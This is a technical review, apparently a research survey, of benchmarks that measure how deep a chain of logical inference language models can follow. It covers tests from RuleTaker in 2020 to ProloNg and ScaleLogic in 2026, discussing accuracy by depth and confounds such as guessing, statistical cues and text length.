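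The work needed for each move also varies. In River Crossing, the solver has to check who would be left together on each bank. In Tower of Hanoi, the moves follow a regular pattern, so a solver can work out some of them without knowing the earlier ones. For example, 20 is divisible by 4 but not by 8, so the 20th move of the shortest solution always moves the third-smallest disk. Claude 3.7 Sonnet almost always solved a 31-move Tower of Hanoi but failed an 11-move River Crossing. Shojaee and colleagues suspect that larger River Crossing puzzles are scarce in training data. They mainly use complexity to compare results within a single puzzle.

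Search-space size is the number of arrangements possible before the solver reads the clues. For a zebra puzzle with N houses and M attributes, it is (N!)ᴹ, or about 10¹⁷ for a 6 × 6 grid. If the clues stated every cell of that grid directly, the search space would be just as large, but the solver would have nothing to deduce.

Lin and colleagues also count conflicts, the points at which the Z3 solver reaches a contradiction and has to backtrack, and average the count over 32 runs. Puzzles with no conflicts usually need only simple forward reasoning, so a chain of 50 if-then rules could have an inference depth of 50 and a conflict count of zero. Conflicts may also be a poor guide to how hard a problem is for models. In *Solver-Hard Is Not Model-Hard* (2026), which used a different solver and problems with 12 to 30 variables, conflicts predicted neither models' accuracy nor the number of tokens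 they used.

State-tracking tests count operations, such as moving an object from one box to another, but later operations can make earlier ones irrelevant. Juran and colleagues analysed a test with seven boxes. In 94 percent of cases where five or more operations had touched a box, its final contents depended on only some of those operations. In the basic version of the test, a model could answer every question by finding the last sentence that mentioned each object.

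Two further measures are closer to inference depth. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) measures the depth of proofs found by an automated prover, but a model may write a shallower or deeper proof. *The Scaling Properties of Implicit Deductive Reasoning in Transformers* (2026) counts the rounds of forward search needed to reach the statement being tested or, if the statement is unprovable, the rounds until nothing new follows. Lookahead, used in graph tests, also counts rounds of search, but only those needed to choose the next move.

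No general formula converts one of these units into another, because each can change while the others stay fixed. A model that handles 100 moves of one puzzle may therefore be reliable only to a depth far below 100 on chains of rules.

### Many steps without much depth

A long calculation can also be shallow. Adding 2,000 numbers takes 1,999 additions. If a solver keeps a running total, each addition depends on the previous one. But the solver can instead add the numbers in pairs, which leaves 1,000 sums, then add those in pairs, and so on until one number is left. This takes 11 rounds, so the inference depth is 11. *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (2025) calls the total number of operations a calculation's size, to distinguish it from depth.

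A model that writes out its work still has to write all 1,999 additions. If each addition has a 0.999 chance of being correct, the model would get the right answer about 14 percent of the time, whether it kept a running total or worked in pairs. A researcher who counted every written step as depth would conclude that the model fails at a depth of 1,999, although the problem's depth is only 11.

Liu, Preechakul and colleagues (2025), in *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis*, call such problems "wide" and contrast them with "deep" ones. Solving many easy Sudokus may take as much total work as solving one hard one, but a solver can fill many blanks in the easy puzzles at the same time, while each blank in the hard one depends on others. Liu and colleagues also describe problems, such as finding the output of a circuit of logic gates, whose sequence of steps no general method can greatly shorten if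 a widely held assumption in complexity theory is true. Rules with several conditions can behave like these gates. For example, "Anyone who is patient and tall is careful" acts as an AND gate.

Liu and colleagues note that these limits apply to the worst case, and that many individual problems may have shortcuts. Knowing that a type of problem can be deep therefore does not establish the depth of a particular test question.

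## How many chained rules could models follow before they were trained to reason at length?

### Models trained on the test's own problems

RuleTaker, which Clark and colleagues released in February 2020, was the first systematic test of whether transformers could chain rules written in English. A program generated small sets of facts and rules, such as "Big people are rough" and "All rough people are green", and derived everything that followed from them. It took true statements from each proof depth and negated other true statements to make false ones. Statements with no proof also counted as false. Clark and colleagues built five datasets of about 100,000 questions each, with maximum depths of 0, 1, 2, 3 and 5, and trained a separate RoBERTa model on each. The table shows the five models' accuracy on the test set that goes to depth 5.

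| Greatest depth in training | Depth 1 | Depth 2 | Depth 3 | Depth 4 | Depth 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 57.9 | 34.3 | 20.4 | 10.2 | 11.2 |
| 1 | 99.0 | 36.8 | 23.1 | 11.4 | 12.3 |
| 2 | 98.8 | 98.8 | 71.1 | 43.4 | 37.2 |
| 3 | 98.5 | 98.8 | 98.5 | 98.8 | 97.6 |
| 5 | 98.4 | 98.4 | 98.8 | 99.2 | 99.8 |

The model trained to depth 5 made almost no errors. The model trained to depth 3 also made almost no errors, even on questions two levels deeper than any it had seen. The model trained only to depth 2 lost 28 points of accuracy at depth 3 and scored below 50 percent at depths 4 and 5.

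The model trained at depth 0 scored near 10 percent on deep true-or-false questions because it had learned that only facts stated in the text were true. It answered "false" to everything else, but the correct answer to most of the deep questions was "true". Answering "true" to every depth-5 question would therefore earn nearly 90 percent, so the scores of 97 to 100 percent at that depth are less impressive than they look.

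Accuracy also depended on wording. Clark and colleagues had crowdworkers rewrite the facts and rules in freer English, so that someone blue might become someone who "often feels rather blue". On these problems, the model trained to depth 5 scored 86 percent at depth 0, 74 percent at depth 1 and 25 percent at depth 4. A model also trained on rewritten problems scored 90 percent at depth 4.

In December 2020, Tafjord and colleagues used ProofWriter to compare two ways of producing a proof. One T5-11B model wrote everything in one pass, giving the answer first and then the proof from its last step backward, so it could not build on earlier conclusions as it wrote. The other model derived one new fact at a time, using the loop described earlier. Both trained on problems up to depth 3. A proof counted as correct only if it exactly matched a valid one.

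| Method and score (percent) | Depth 3 | Depth 4 | Depth 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole proof at once, answers | 99.2 | 95.4 | 72.9 |
| Whole proof at once, proofs | 93.4 | 69.9 | 27.4 |
| One step at a time, answers | 99.7 | 99.7 | 98.9 |
| One step at a time, proofs | 90.4 | 88.9 | 87.8 |

The stepwise model stayed accurate on deeper questions because each of its steps was still a depth-1 problem. The whole-proof model often reached the right answer without a correct proof. When Tafjord and colleagues asked it separately about each step of its correct depth-5 proofs, it confirmed every step for only about half of them. Training on deeper problems largely solved the problem of incorrect proofs, and a whole-proof model trained to depth 5 got 89 percent of depth-5 proofs right.

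The comparison slightly favours the stepwise model. Some training problems had conclusions up to depth 7, and the stepwise model was trained to derive these, while the other model was trained only on questions up to depth 3. The stepwise method is also wasteful, since it derives everything that follows from the premises before checking whether the question is among the results.

### Statistical cues in generated problems

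A model can score well on generated problems without learning a general method of chaining rules. Zhang, Li and colleagues demonstrated this with BERT, a small transformer similar to RoBERTa, in *On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data* (2022). They first set its weights by hand so that nearly every layer applied the rules once. This version solved every problem up to depth 10, showing that BERT can represent the correct method.

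They then trained ordinary BERT models on problems up to depth 6 from two generators. One generator sampled facts and rules at random, then computed which statements were true. The other first assigned each statement a truth value, then generated rules consistent with those values. Either could produce any problem of the permitted size, so a model that had learned to chain rules should have done equally well on both.

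BERT scored 95.5 percent at depth 6 when its training and test problems both came from the first generator. On problems from the second, the same model scored 90 percent at depth 4 and 57 percent at depth 6. A model trained on the second generator did even worse on the first, falling from 97 percent at depth 0 to 67 percent at depth 1. Training on both brought accuracy back to nearly perfect. When Zhang and colleagues then adjusted the second generator to allow more alternative proofs, accuracy at depth 6 dropped to 55 percent.

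Zhang and colleagues trace these failures to cues inherent in the logic. Adding a rule can never make a provable statement unprovable, so statements tend to be true more often in problems with more rules. In the first generator's problems with 80 rules, 93 percent of the answers are "true", and a model can exploit this by estimating the number of rules. When they rebalanced the training data to remove most of this cue, accuracy on the other generator's depth-6 problems rose from 57 to 68 percent. Removing every cue is impractical, because balancing just three of them, for a single combination of values, would require generating at least 56 times as many problems.

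RuleTaker's near-perfect scores may therefore not carry over to problems that its generator didn't produce. Some of Clark and colleagues' own results also suggest this. Deleting a sentence that every proof needed changed the correct answer from true to false, but the model changed its answer only 81 percent of the time. On their largest hand-written set of rules, about an electrical circuit, the model trained to depth 5 scored 77 percent, lower than the 97.5 percent scored by the model trained to depth 1.

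The objection is weaker against ProofWriter's stepwise proofs, because a model can't determine which fact to derive next just by counting the rules. The stepwise model also got 97 percent of proofs right on hand-written problems it had not trained on, compared with 84.5 percent for the model that wrote whole proofs.

### GPT-3 and InstructGPT in 2022

General-purpose models had not trained on these generators. *Selection-Inference* (Creswell, Shanahan and Higgins, 2022) tested such models on 50 logic tasks and found that they did fairly well on single steps but struggled to combine several. It then had a model with 7 billion parameters alternate between selecting premises and drawing one conclusion from them, in a loop similar to ProofWriter's but without fine-tuning. This more than doubled the model's performance on ten tasks.

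In September 2022, Saparov and He tested six models from the GPT-3 family on PrOntoQA, a test they built from chains like the one about Fae the cat. Each prompt contained eight problems with written-out solutions, followed by a new problem that needed one, three or five steps. The rules were true ("all cats are carnivores"), false ("all mammals are cats") or about invented categories ("every wumpus is an impus"). Each combination of conditions had 400 problems.

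Only the newest model, text-davinci-002, did better than chance. It is a version of InstructGPT, which is GPT-3 with further training on human feedback. On problems with invented categories, it handled one and three steps well. At five steps, it gave a valid proof for only 54.5 percent of problems when the premises appeared in the reverse of the order needed. A model that merely guesses "true" or "false" doesn't produce a valid proof, so Saparov and He are too harsh in describing this result as chance level.

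Accuracy was about the same or slightly lower with false categories. It was much higher with true categories and did not drop as the number of steps rose from three to five, because the model could use what it already knew to skip steps.

Saparov and He tried two ways to improve the five-step result, testing each on 100 problems. Combining 40 attempts per problem gave 56 percent, and showing the model examples of backtracking from dead ends gave 55 percent, so neither made a clear difference. The model usually went wrong by taking a valid step that led away from the goal, an error that a later section examines.

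PrOntoQA also shows that prompted models can use shortcuts. In an early version, only one sentence mentioned the property in the question, and InstructGPT could get almost every true-or-false answer right from that sentence alone. Saparov and He added a distractor sentence with the opposite property to prevent this.

### GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in 2023 and 2024

GPT-4 could follow longer chains than GPT-3.5, but its accuracy still fell as proofs got deeper. In *LINC*, Olausson, Gu and colleagues (2023) gave both models 60 ProofWriter problems at each depth from 0 to 5. The possible answers were true, false and uncertain, so guessing would score 33 percent. They prompted the models to write out their reasoning and took a majority vote over ten attempts. GPT-3.5 solved some problems at depth 1 but did no better than guessing at greater depths. GPT-4 did better than guessing at every depth and averaged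 about 72 percent.

Olausson and colleagues also had the models translate each problem into formal logic and let a theorem prover do the deduction. GPT-3.5 then scored 96 percent and GPT-4 scored 98 percent, so both could read the sentences well enough, and most of the earlier errors must have come from the reasoning. Pan, Albalak and colleagues (2023), in *Logic-LM*, likewise found that a solver helped more on deeper problems. Olausson and colleagues' prompts may have made the models look somewhat weaker than they were, because the worked examples came from a different dataset, with about 5 premises per problem, whereas the ProofWriter problems had about 19.

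*Premise Order Matters in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2024) tested models on proofs that used 4 to 12 rules, with 200 problems for each number of rules. The problems used invented words, and every conclusion was provable. A model got credit only if its whole proof was valid, so guessing could not help. The table shows GPT-4-turbo's accuracy, in percent, when the rules were shuffled.

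| Distracting rules | 4 rules needed | 6 | 8 | 10 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98.8 | 98.3 | 93.5 | 87.3 | 80.8 |
| 5 | 99.0 | 96.7 | 82.2 | 74.2 | 57.2 |
| 10 | 97.7 | 90.3 | 70.5 | 53.7 | 40.0 |

Ten distractors made almost no difference to GPT-4-turbo's accuracy on 4-rule problems but halved it on 12-rule problems. Accuracy fell much faster than geometric decay as the number of rules grew. If accuracy per step had stayed at the level implied by the 4-rule problems, the model would have solved 96 percent of the 12-rule problems without distractors and 93 percent of those with ten.

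The order of the rules mattered almost as much as distractors. GPT-4-turbo solved 96.5 percent of problems when the 12 rules appeared in the order the proof used them, with no distractors. GPT-3.5-turbo solved 30 percent of the same problems, but only about 1 percent when the rules were shuffled. Chen and colleagues suggest that models reason more easily when reading from left to right than when looking back and forth through the premises.

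All of these tests rely mainly on if-then rules applied forwards. *Multi-LogiEval* (Patel, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2024) added many other kinds of step, such as concluding that it did not rain from "if it rained, the street is wet" and "the street is not wet". It combined up to five such steps in short stories and asked yes-or-no questions about them. On propositional logic problems, GPT-4's accuracy from depth 1 to depth 5 was 89, 70, 82, 72 and 67 percent, and ChatGPT's was 92, 56, 64, 63 and 44 percent.

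These figures suggest that models can struggle with unfamiliar kinds of step at depth 2, but they are a poor basis for estimating how deep models could reason reliably. Each depth used a different mixture of rules, which may explain why GPT-4 did better at depth 3 than at depth 2. There were only 45 propositional problems at depth 5, so the Wilson interval for GPT-4's 67 percent runs from 52 to 79 percent. The random baseline that Patel and colleagues report also implies that about nine in ten depth-5 questions had the same answer, so a model that always gave that answer would have outscored GPT-4.

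### The reliable depth of each generation

The next table gives reliable depths at a threshold of 80 percent after correcting for guesses. Before correction, that threshold is 90 percent on true-or-false questions and about 87 percent on questions with three possible answers. Proofs need no correction, so their threshold is simply 80 percent.

| Model and test | Reliable depth |
|---|---|
| RoBERTa trained to depth 5, RuleTaker answers (2020) | at least 5 |
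| T5-11B trained to depth 3, whole proofs at once (2020) | 3 |
| T5-11B trained to depth 3, one step at a time (2020) | at least 5 |
| BERT, test from the same generator as training (2022) | at least 6 |
| BERT, test from the other generator (2022) | 4 or 0, depending on the training generator |
| InstructGPT, invented categories in reverse order (2022) | below 5 |
| GPT-3.5, ProofWriter answers (2023) | at most 1 |
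| GPT-4, ProofWriter answers (2023) | below 5 |
| GPT-4-turbo, shuffled rules, 10 distractors (2024) | 6 rules |
| GPT-4-turbo, shuffled rules, 5 distractors (2024) | 9 rules |
| GPT-4-turbo, shuffled rules, no distractors (2024) | at least 12 rules |

The ProofWriter entry for GPT-4 is inferred from its average accuracy across depths. Its accuracy fell with depth, so it must have been below 72 percent at depth 5. The GPT-4-turbo entries give the number of rules in a proof, which can be greater than the proof's depth.

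Only the fine-tuned models in the table were trained on problems like those in the test, so the table isn't evidence that reliable depth fell between 2020 and 2023. Comparing models on the same test is safer, and in both tests that included GPT-3.5 and a version of GPT-4, the GPT-4 model did much better.

Four of the entries are lower bounds because the test ended before the model's accuracy fell below the threshold. The questions stopped at depth 5 in RuleTaker and ProofWriter, at depth 6 in the BERT experiments and at 12 rules in the GPT-4-turbo test. GPT-4-turbo's accuracy had already fallen to 81 percent at 12 rules, so its limit was probably close. RoBERTa's accuracy did not decline up to depth 5, so there is no basis for estimating its limit.

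## How many chained rules can reasoning models follow?

McGinness and Baumgartner gave PrOntoQA problems to leading models from December 2023, September 2024 and June 2025, whereas most of the tests described so far used one set of problems on one generation of models. They generated 100 one-step, 100 two-step and 100 three-step problems, with distractors and rules that are false in the real world.

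They also tried six prompts. These were the plain question, an instruction to reason step by step, a worked example, and three prompts that each explained a different strategy from automated theorem proving. The table shows the percentage of correct answers under four of the prompts, averaged over the three depths.

| Model | Plain question | "Step by step" | Worked example | Taught to work forward from the facts |
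|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 (2023) | 47 | 65 | 66 | 69 |
| Gemini Pro (2023) | 48 | 41 | 74 | 72 |
| GPT-4 (2023) | 83 | 75 | 94 | 95 |
| Claude 3 Opus (2024) | 83 | 84 | 85 | 97 |
| GPT-4o (2024) | 93 | 93 | 93 | 95 |
| Llama 3.1 405B (2024) | 73 | 86 | 92 | 98 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (2025) | 94 | 96 | 92 | 97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (2025) | 99 | 99 | 99 | 100 |
| o3 (2025) | 97 | 91 | 100 | 100 |

On the plain question, the best score rose from 83 percent in 2023 (GPT-4) to 93 percent in 2024 (GPT-4o). But GPT-4's replies averaged two tokens and GPT-4o's averaged 300, so this column compares a model that answered immediately with one that wrote out its steps. With a worked example in its prompt, GPT-4 scored 94 percent and the gap disappeared. Telling GPT-4 to reason step by step without an example lowered its score to 75 percent.

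GPT-4 scored highest, just under 99 percent, when the researchers taught it to work backward from the question. No 2024 model did better under any prompt. But GPT-4 followed the backward order in fewer than half of its correct answers, whereas DeepSeek-R1 followed it in 97 percent.

In an earlier paper on the 2023 and 2024 models, McGinness and Baumgartner (2025), in *Large Language Models' Reasoning Stalls*, concluded that progress had stalled over those months. That paper also reports how much accuracy varied between the three depths. When GPT-4 answered in a word, its best and worst depths differed by about 24 percentage points. With a worked example the difference was about 8 points, and with the forward strategy about 4. (The two papers disagree on one entry in the table, Gemini Pro's 41 percent, which the earlier one gives as 62.)

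The reasoning models of 2025 made almost no errors, but three steps are too few to show how much deeper they could go. At the threshold used in the last section, 80 percent after correction for guessing, GPT-4 with the forward strategy already had a reliable depth of at least 3, as does o3.

### Prolog programs up to depth 22

To find where newer models fail, Al-Negheimish and colleagues built ProloNg, a set of 2,400 questions about Prolog programs. A typical rule is

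`p(X,Y) :- q(Y,X), s(X).`

The rule means that p holds between X and Y if q holds between Y and X and s holds of X. The order of the names matters, so to prove p(o1,o2), a model has to prove q(o2,o1) rather than q(o1,o2).

The generator starts from a conclusion and writes a rule for it with a few conditions, often two. It then writes rules for those conditions, and continues until one branch reaches the chosen depth. The other branches stop at random points before that depth, and every branch ends in a fact.

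Each program comes with two questions. One has a complete proof, while the other's proof fails because a single fact contains the wrong name. There are 100 programs for each even depth from 0 to 22, so each depth has 200 questions, and guessing would get half of them right.

The researchers tested eight reasoning models released between February and April 2026, setting reasoning effort to high where they could. All eight were nearly perfect on the shallowest problems, but most approached chance beyond depth 10. GPT-5.5 stayed accurate until depth 16 and scored 67 percent at depth 20. Claude Opus 4.7 did about as well as GPT-5.5 until depth 12, but its accuracy fell sharply between depths 14 and 16 and was near chance at depth 22. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the best open model, got fewer than half the questions right at depth 22 because it called almost everything unprovable.

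A program of depth 20 requires far more than 20 steps, because each rule has several conditions and each condition needs its own proof. The median program at this depth has 1,820 rules, and a complete proof has to establish about 4,250 separate statements, each by applying a rule or finding a matching fact. GPT-5.5's score of 67 percent falls to 34 percent after correction for guessing. This implies an accuracy of about 95 percent per step if we treat the problem as 20 successive steps, or about 99.97 percent per statement if we treat it as 4,250 statements that must all be right.

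This also affects comparisons with older models. GPT-4-turbo solved 81 percent of shuffled English problems whose proofs used 12 rules. ProloNg programs have a median of 9 rules at depth 4 and 23 at depth 6. Counted in rules, GPT-4-turbo's limit therefore corresponds to a ProloNg depth of only about 4 or 5, but this is at best a rough guide because the two tests differ in many other ways.

Al-Negheimish and colleagues allowed most models 64,000 output tokens, and the three Qwen models 82,000. They accept that a higher limit might raise accuracy on the deepest problems. At depth 22, a limit of 64,000 allows about 11 tokens per statement in the proof, which leaves little room to look up rules and check work. The two Qwen3.5 models ran out of tokens on some problems even at depth 10.

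But most of the other models stopped long before the token limit, so the limit does not explain why they stopped. GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4-mini, Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro averaged fewer than 20,000 output tokens at every depth. At depth 20, this is under five tokens per statement, barely enough to name each one once, so these models can't have written out the whole proof carefully.

### Separating depth from the length of the text

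The second set of problems by Al-Negheimish and colleagues varies depth without changing the length of the text. It contains 50 programs of depth 10, and the questions at every depth use these same programs because they are about intermediate conclusions as well as the final one. The table shows the average percent accuracy of four open models, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and the three Qwen models.

| Depth | Original programs | Median tokens | Shared programs | Median tokens |
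|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.1 | 133 | 85.5 | 2,604 |
| 2 | 99.1 | 197 | 83.3 | 2,604 |
| 4 | 97.8 | 351 | 77.3 | 2,604 |
| 6 | 89.5 | 690 | 76.5 | 2,604 |
| 8 | 84.3 | 1,329 | 74.7 | 2,604 |
| 10 | 69.8 | 2,543 | 68.3 | 2,604 |

Longer text and deeper reasoning both lower scores. At depth 0, a model only has to check whether a fact is in the text, yet lengthening the text from 133 tokens to about 2,600 lowered the score by almost 14 points. Increasing the depth from 0 to 10 in the longer text lowered it by another 17. The depth 10 scores are nearly the same in the two sets, as expected, because the programs at that depth are of the same kind and length.

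A statistical fit to the results from the shared programs also gave depth and text length similar weight. An increase of one standard deviation in depth multiplied the odds of a correct answer by about 0.70, and an increase of one standard deviation in length multiplied them by about 0.58. The estimate for length is less reliable because it relies on chance differences in length among only 50 programs.

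In the shared programs, deeper questions also require more steps in total. A question about an intermediate conclusion needs only the part of the program below it, while the question at depth 10 needs all of the rules, typically about 95. Some of the 17 points may therefore reflect the number of steps rather than the need to do them in sequence. Separating the two effects would require programs with the same number of rules, arranged either as one long chain or as many short ones.

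The averages also hide differences between models. They include Qwen3.5-4B, which is tiny by current standards, and leave out GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, so the table doesn't show that the strongest models fail to find a fact in a text of 2,600 tokens.

### Choosing between four possible conclusions

ProloNg needs almost no search because only one rule leads to each conclusion. Its rules also combine conditions only with "and". In *How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) built a test called ScaleLogic that requires search and includes other kinds of rules. They built it mainly to study training, but also used it to evaluate six existing models.

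Each problem lists some facts and rules in English, with invented words for the properties, and offers four conclusions, exactly one of which follows. The generator writes a full proof for each conclusion, then breaks three of the proofs by removing a premise or negating part of one, for example by changing "Alice is a cat" to "Alice is not a cat". Because the break can be anywhere in the proof, a model can't find the right answer by checking only the first or last step.

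The evaluation used the richest of five versions of the logic. Its rules can contain "and", "or" and "not", and can apply to everyone or to one named person. Rules with "or" are particularly awkward to reason with. If every pet is a cat or a dog, knowing that Alice is a pet doesn't establish that she is a cat. The model has to show that she isn't a dog, or that both possibilities lead to the same conclusion.

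Wang and colleagues posed 30 problems at each even depth from 4 to 32. Guessing would get a quarter of them right. The two models they class as non-reasoning came close to that level, GPT-4o by depth 8 and DeepSeek-V3.1 by depth 20. The four reasoning models (DeepSeek-R1, GPT-5.4-mini, Kimi-K2.5 and Qwen3.5-397B) did better, although their accuracy fell markedly beyond depth 12.

Of the six models, only Qwen3.5-397B remained above chance at depth 32, and only it reached 40 percent at depth 28. A model with 4 billion parameters matched that 40 percent after training on ScaleLogic itself.

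With 30 problems per depth, these results are imprecise. If a model solves 12 of 30, the Wilson interval for its accuracy is 25 to 58 percent, which barely includes the accuracy expected from guessing. The general order of the models is more trustworthy than any exact depth. The comparison does test GPT-4o and reasoning models on identical problems, unlike ProloNg, whose eight models are all reasoning models from 2026. It also shows that a non-reasoning model can stay accurate at considerably greater depths than GPT-4o did.

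### Chains of equalities

A much larger gap appears in a simpler task. In *How Well Do LLMs Perform on the Simplest Long-Chain Reasoning Tasks*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave models a random list of equalities between variables and asked whether two of them must be equal. For example, if a1 = a2 and a2 = a3, then a1 = a3. The depth of a question is the smallest number of equalities that connect the pair.

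In the version with 144 variables, DeepSeek-V3.2 without thinking got about 4 percent of questions wrong at depth 1, where the text states the equality. Its error rate was 58 percent at depth 2 and about 85 percent at depth 3. The May 2025 update of DeepSeek-R1 got 0.04 percent of questions wrong at depth 3 and 0.78 percent at depth 7.

At depth 3, V3.2 did worse than random guessing, which would be wrong only half the time, though Zheng and colleagues describe its results as nearly random. Any pair with a measurable depth is connected, so the correct answer at every depth is "yes". V3.2 was therefore answering "no" to most pairs that it could not connect directly. A model that always answered "yes" would score perfectly on this curve, so the curve alone can't show that R1 was reasoning.

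Error rates over all questions, including those about pairs that are not connected, give better evidence. Zheng and colleagues varied the proportion of possible equalities that the text stated and recorded each model's highest average error rate. With 144 variables, that rate was above 90 percent for V3.2 without thinking and about 1 percent with thinking turned on. It was also about 1 percent for GPT-5-mini, and 3.4 percent for R1. Gemini 3 Flash, which the researchers count as a non-reasoning model, reached 22 percent, so models without extended thinking vary widely.

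R1 made most of its errors when the text stated roughly 70 equalities, the number at which the chains between connected variables are longest. V3.2 without thinking did worst with several times as many equalities, when there were more chains but they were shorter. This supports the view that depth was the main difficulty for R1 but not for V3.2.

R1's error rate also grew faster with depth than geometric decay in accuracy predicts. When errors are this rare, a constant step accuracy would make the error rate nearly proportional to depth, so 0.04 percent at depth 3 would become about 0.09 percent at depth 7. The observed rate was over eight times higher. R1 still solved more than 99 percent of the questions at depth 7, so its reliable depth on this task is at least 7 even at a 99 percent threshold.

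Problem size mattered as well as depth. With 200 variables, R1's error rate exceeded 10 percent at some densities, even when each prompt contained only one question. R1 made more errors when the researchers asked ten questions in a row about the same list than when they asked one.

### Written proofs and unfamiliar steps

All of these tests score a final answer. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* presents ProofGrid, a benchmark that requires models to write a complete proof that a program can check. The proofs use a small formal language, which the prompt explains in a few pages with examples.

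The basic writing task has 400 problems. Because the language was new to the models, they often made mistakes that had little to do with logic, such as leaving out a bracket or taking the left half of an "and" statement when they had named the right half. Every proof was therefore scored by two checkers, a strict one and one that allows such slips but still rejects invalid reasoning. The table shows the percentage of proofs that each checker accepted.

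| Model | Forgiving checker | Strict checker |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 15 | 10 |
| GPT-4.1 | 35 | 23 |
| o3-mini | 41 | 25 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (May 2025) | 60 | 21 |
| o3 | 80 | 53 |
| GPT-5 | 92 | 62 |
| GPT-5.2 | 98 | 84 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 99 | 93 |

A model can't get these scores by guessing, and the rise from GPT-4o to GPT-5.2 is one of the largest measured on a single deductive task. The proofs are moderately long. The shortest correct proof that any model found for each problem had a median length of 19 lines and a maximum of 61. The inference depth is lower than the number of lines because many lines don't depend on each other. Three quarters of the problems also involve no more than three basic statements, so there are at most eight combinations of true and false to consider.

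ProofGrid also includes tasks in which models check proofs written by someone else. The strongest models' accuracy on these tasks barely falls as the proofs get longer. Checking a proof takes much less sequential work than writing one, so this result doesn't show that depth has stopped mattering. A model can compare each line with the earlier lines as written, so it doesn't have to derive line 10 before judging line 11. Mistakes can still accumulate over many lines, but misjudging one line doesn't create a false premise for the next. Most of the proofs in the basic checking task are also short.

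Reasoning models still do poorly on harder problems of a similar kind. In another ProofGrid writing task, built from computationally hard problems, o3 scored 22 percent and o4-mini 6 percent.

The type of step matters too. *JustLogic* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) combines seven forms of argument into problems with proofs of one to seven steps, and models must judge whether a statement is true, false or uncertain. GPT-4o scored 66 percent and DeepSeek-R1 scored 81 percent. GPT-5.5, tested in a later version of the paper, scored 89 percent overall and 84 percent on proofs of six or seven steps. The accuracy of o1-mini, an early reasoning model, fell so quickly as proofs got longer that it did no better than GPT-4o on proofs of four or more steps.

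When the number of steps was held fixed, including a proof by contradiction lowered accuracy by about 10 points on average across the models, and including an ordinary if-then step raised it by about 6. The depth a model reliably reaches on chains of if-then rules may therefore overstate how well it handles other forms of argument.

JustLogic is weak evidence about depth, partly because its proof size counts all steps, and only 2 percent of the seven-step problems are a single chain of seven. Chen and colleagues also found a flaw in their own benchmark. The statements whose answer is "uncertain" come from outside the text, whereas the others always appear in it. A simple rule that exploits this and a difference in wording scores almost 80 percent without any reasoning. DeepSeek-R1 scores 81 percent, which is hardly better, although this doesn't show that it used the shortcut.

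### Why the tests disagree

The disagreement is greatest for two models from the same family. In the test by Juran and colleagues described earlier, DeepSeek-V4-Flash made no errors on 166 problems with 13 to 20 mandatory steps, even at low reasoning effort. The larger DeepSeek-V4-Pro did no better than guessing on ProloNg programs of depth 22 at high effort. The smaller model is unlikely to be the better reasoner, so the difference must come mostly from the problems.

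The amount of work at each depth is probably the largest factor. Because ProloNg's rules branch, the median number of rules rises from 95 at depth 10 to 1,820 at depth 20. ScaleLogic's generator caps the number of rules at the number of possible conclusions times the maximum depth, or 128 for its deepest problems. A model that reached depth 20 in both tests would have done far more work in ProloNg.

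Yet reasoning models began to fail on ScaleLogic at about depth 12, with far less text to read. Its "or" rules and its three broken proofs are the most likely reasons. When Wang and colleagues trained a small model, richer kinds of rules also meant that each increase in depth took more training to learn. But they tested existing models only on the richest version of the logic, so there is no direct measurement of how much deeper those models could go with plain if-then rules.

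Keeping track of names may add to ProloNg's difficulty. PrOntoQA problems typically follow one individual through a series of categories, while a ProloNg rule can swap the order of two names at any step. If a model loses track of the order once, it will look for a fact that isn't there. Al-Negheimish and colleagues did not test a version without the swaps, so this explanation is still a guess, though it would be easy to check.

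The shape of an accuracy curve can also depend on how often each answer is correct at each depth. *Curriculum Learning Teaches LLMs Long-Horizon Implicit Reasoning, Up To A Limit* (2026) describes a set of proof problems with depths up to 5 in which a model that always answered "unknown" would score 66 percent at depth 0 and 4 percent at depth 5. Its accuracy would fall steeply with depth even though it did no reasoning. ProloNg avoids this by having equal numbers of provable and unprovable questions at every depth.

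Requiring a written proof removes the problem of guessing, but models can then lose points for errors of form. Under ProofGrid's strict checker, GPT-5 loses 30 points, mostly for such errors. A depth curve based on strict proofs would therefore partly measure how well a model handles unfamiliar notation, and longer proofs give it more chances to make these errors.

The number of rules that reasoning models can follow therefore depends on the model and the test. On plain chains with little irrelevant text, some open models of 2026 are reliable to at least 20 steps, and their limits are still unknown. When every step branches and the text runs to tens of thousands of tokens, GPT-5.5 starts to fail between depths 16 and 20, and most other models fail by about depth 10. The newest models in these tests came out in April 2026, so the figures don't cover the GPT-6 or Claude Fable models.

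## What do Tower of Hanoi and zebra puzzles show as they are made larger?

The tests described so far make a problem deeper by adding rules to a chain. Researchers can also enlarge a puzzle without adding rules, by adding disks, houses or travellers. The two best-known examples are difficult for different reasons. Finding the short answer to a zebra puzzle can take a long deduction. Tower of Hanoi can be solved by a simple procedure, but the solution soon runs to hundreds of moves as disks are added.

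### How size sets the difficulty

In a small zebra puzzle from Lin and colleagues, the solver must match three people (Arnold, Eric and Peter) and three drinks (tea, water and milk) to a row of three houses. Peter lives in the second house. Arnold lives directly to the left of the water drinker, who lives directly to the left of the milk drinker. Arnold must therefore live in the first house, the water drinker in the second and the milk drinker in the third, so Peter drinks water, Eric drinks milk and Arnold drinks tea.

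Three names can go into three houses in 3 × 2 × 1 = 6 ways, and so can three drinks, so the example has 36 possible arrangements. A puzzle with N houses and M attributes has (N!)ᴹ arrangements, which is about 10¹⁷ for a 6 × 6 grid, although the answer has only 36 cells. In larger puzzles, the solver more often has to assume something, follow it to a contradiction and go back. The general problem is NP-complete, so solutions are easy to check, but there is probably no fast method for finding them in every large puzzle. Lin and colleagues infer that the amount of reasoning a model has to write may grow exponentially with puzzle size.

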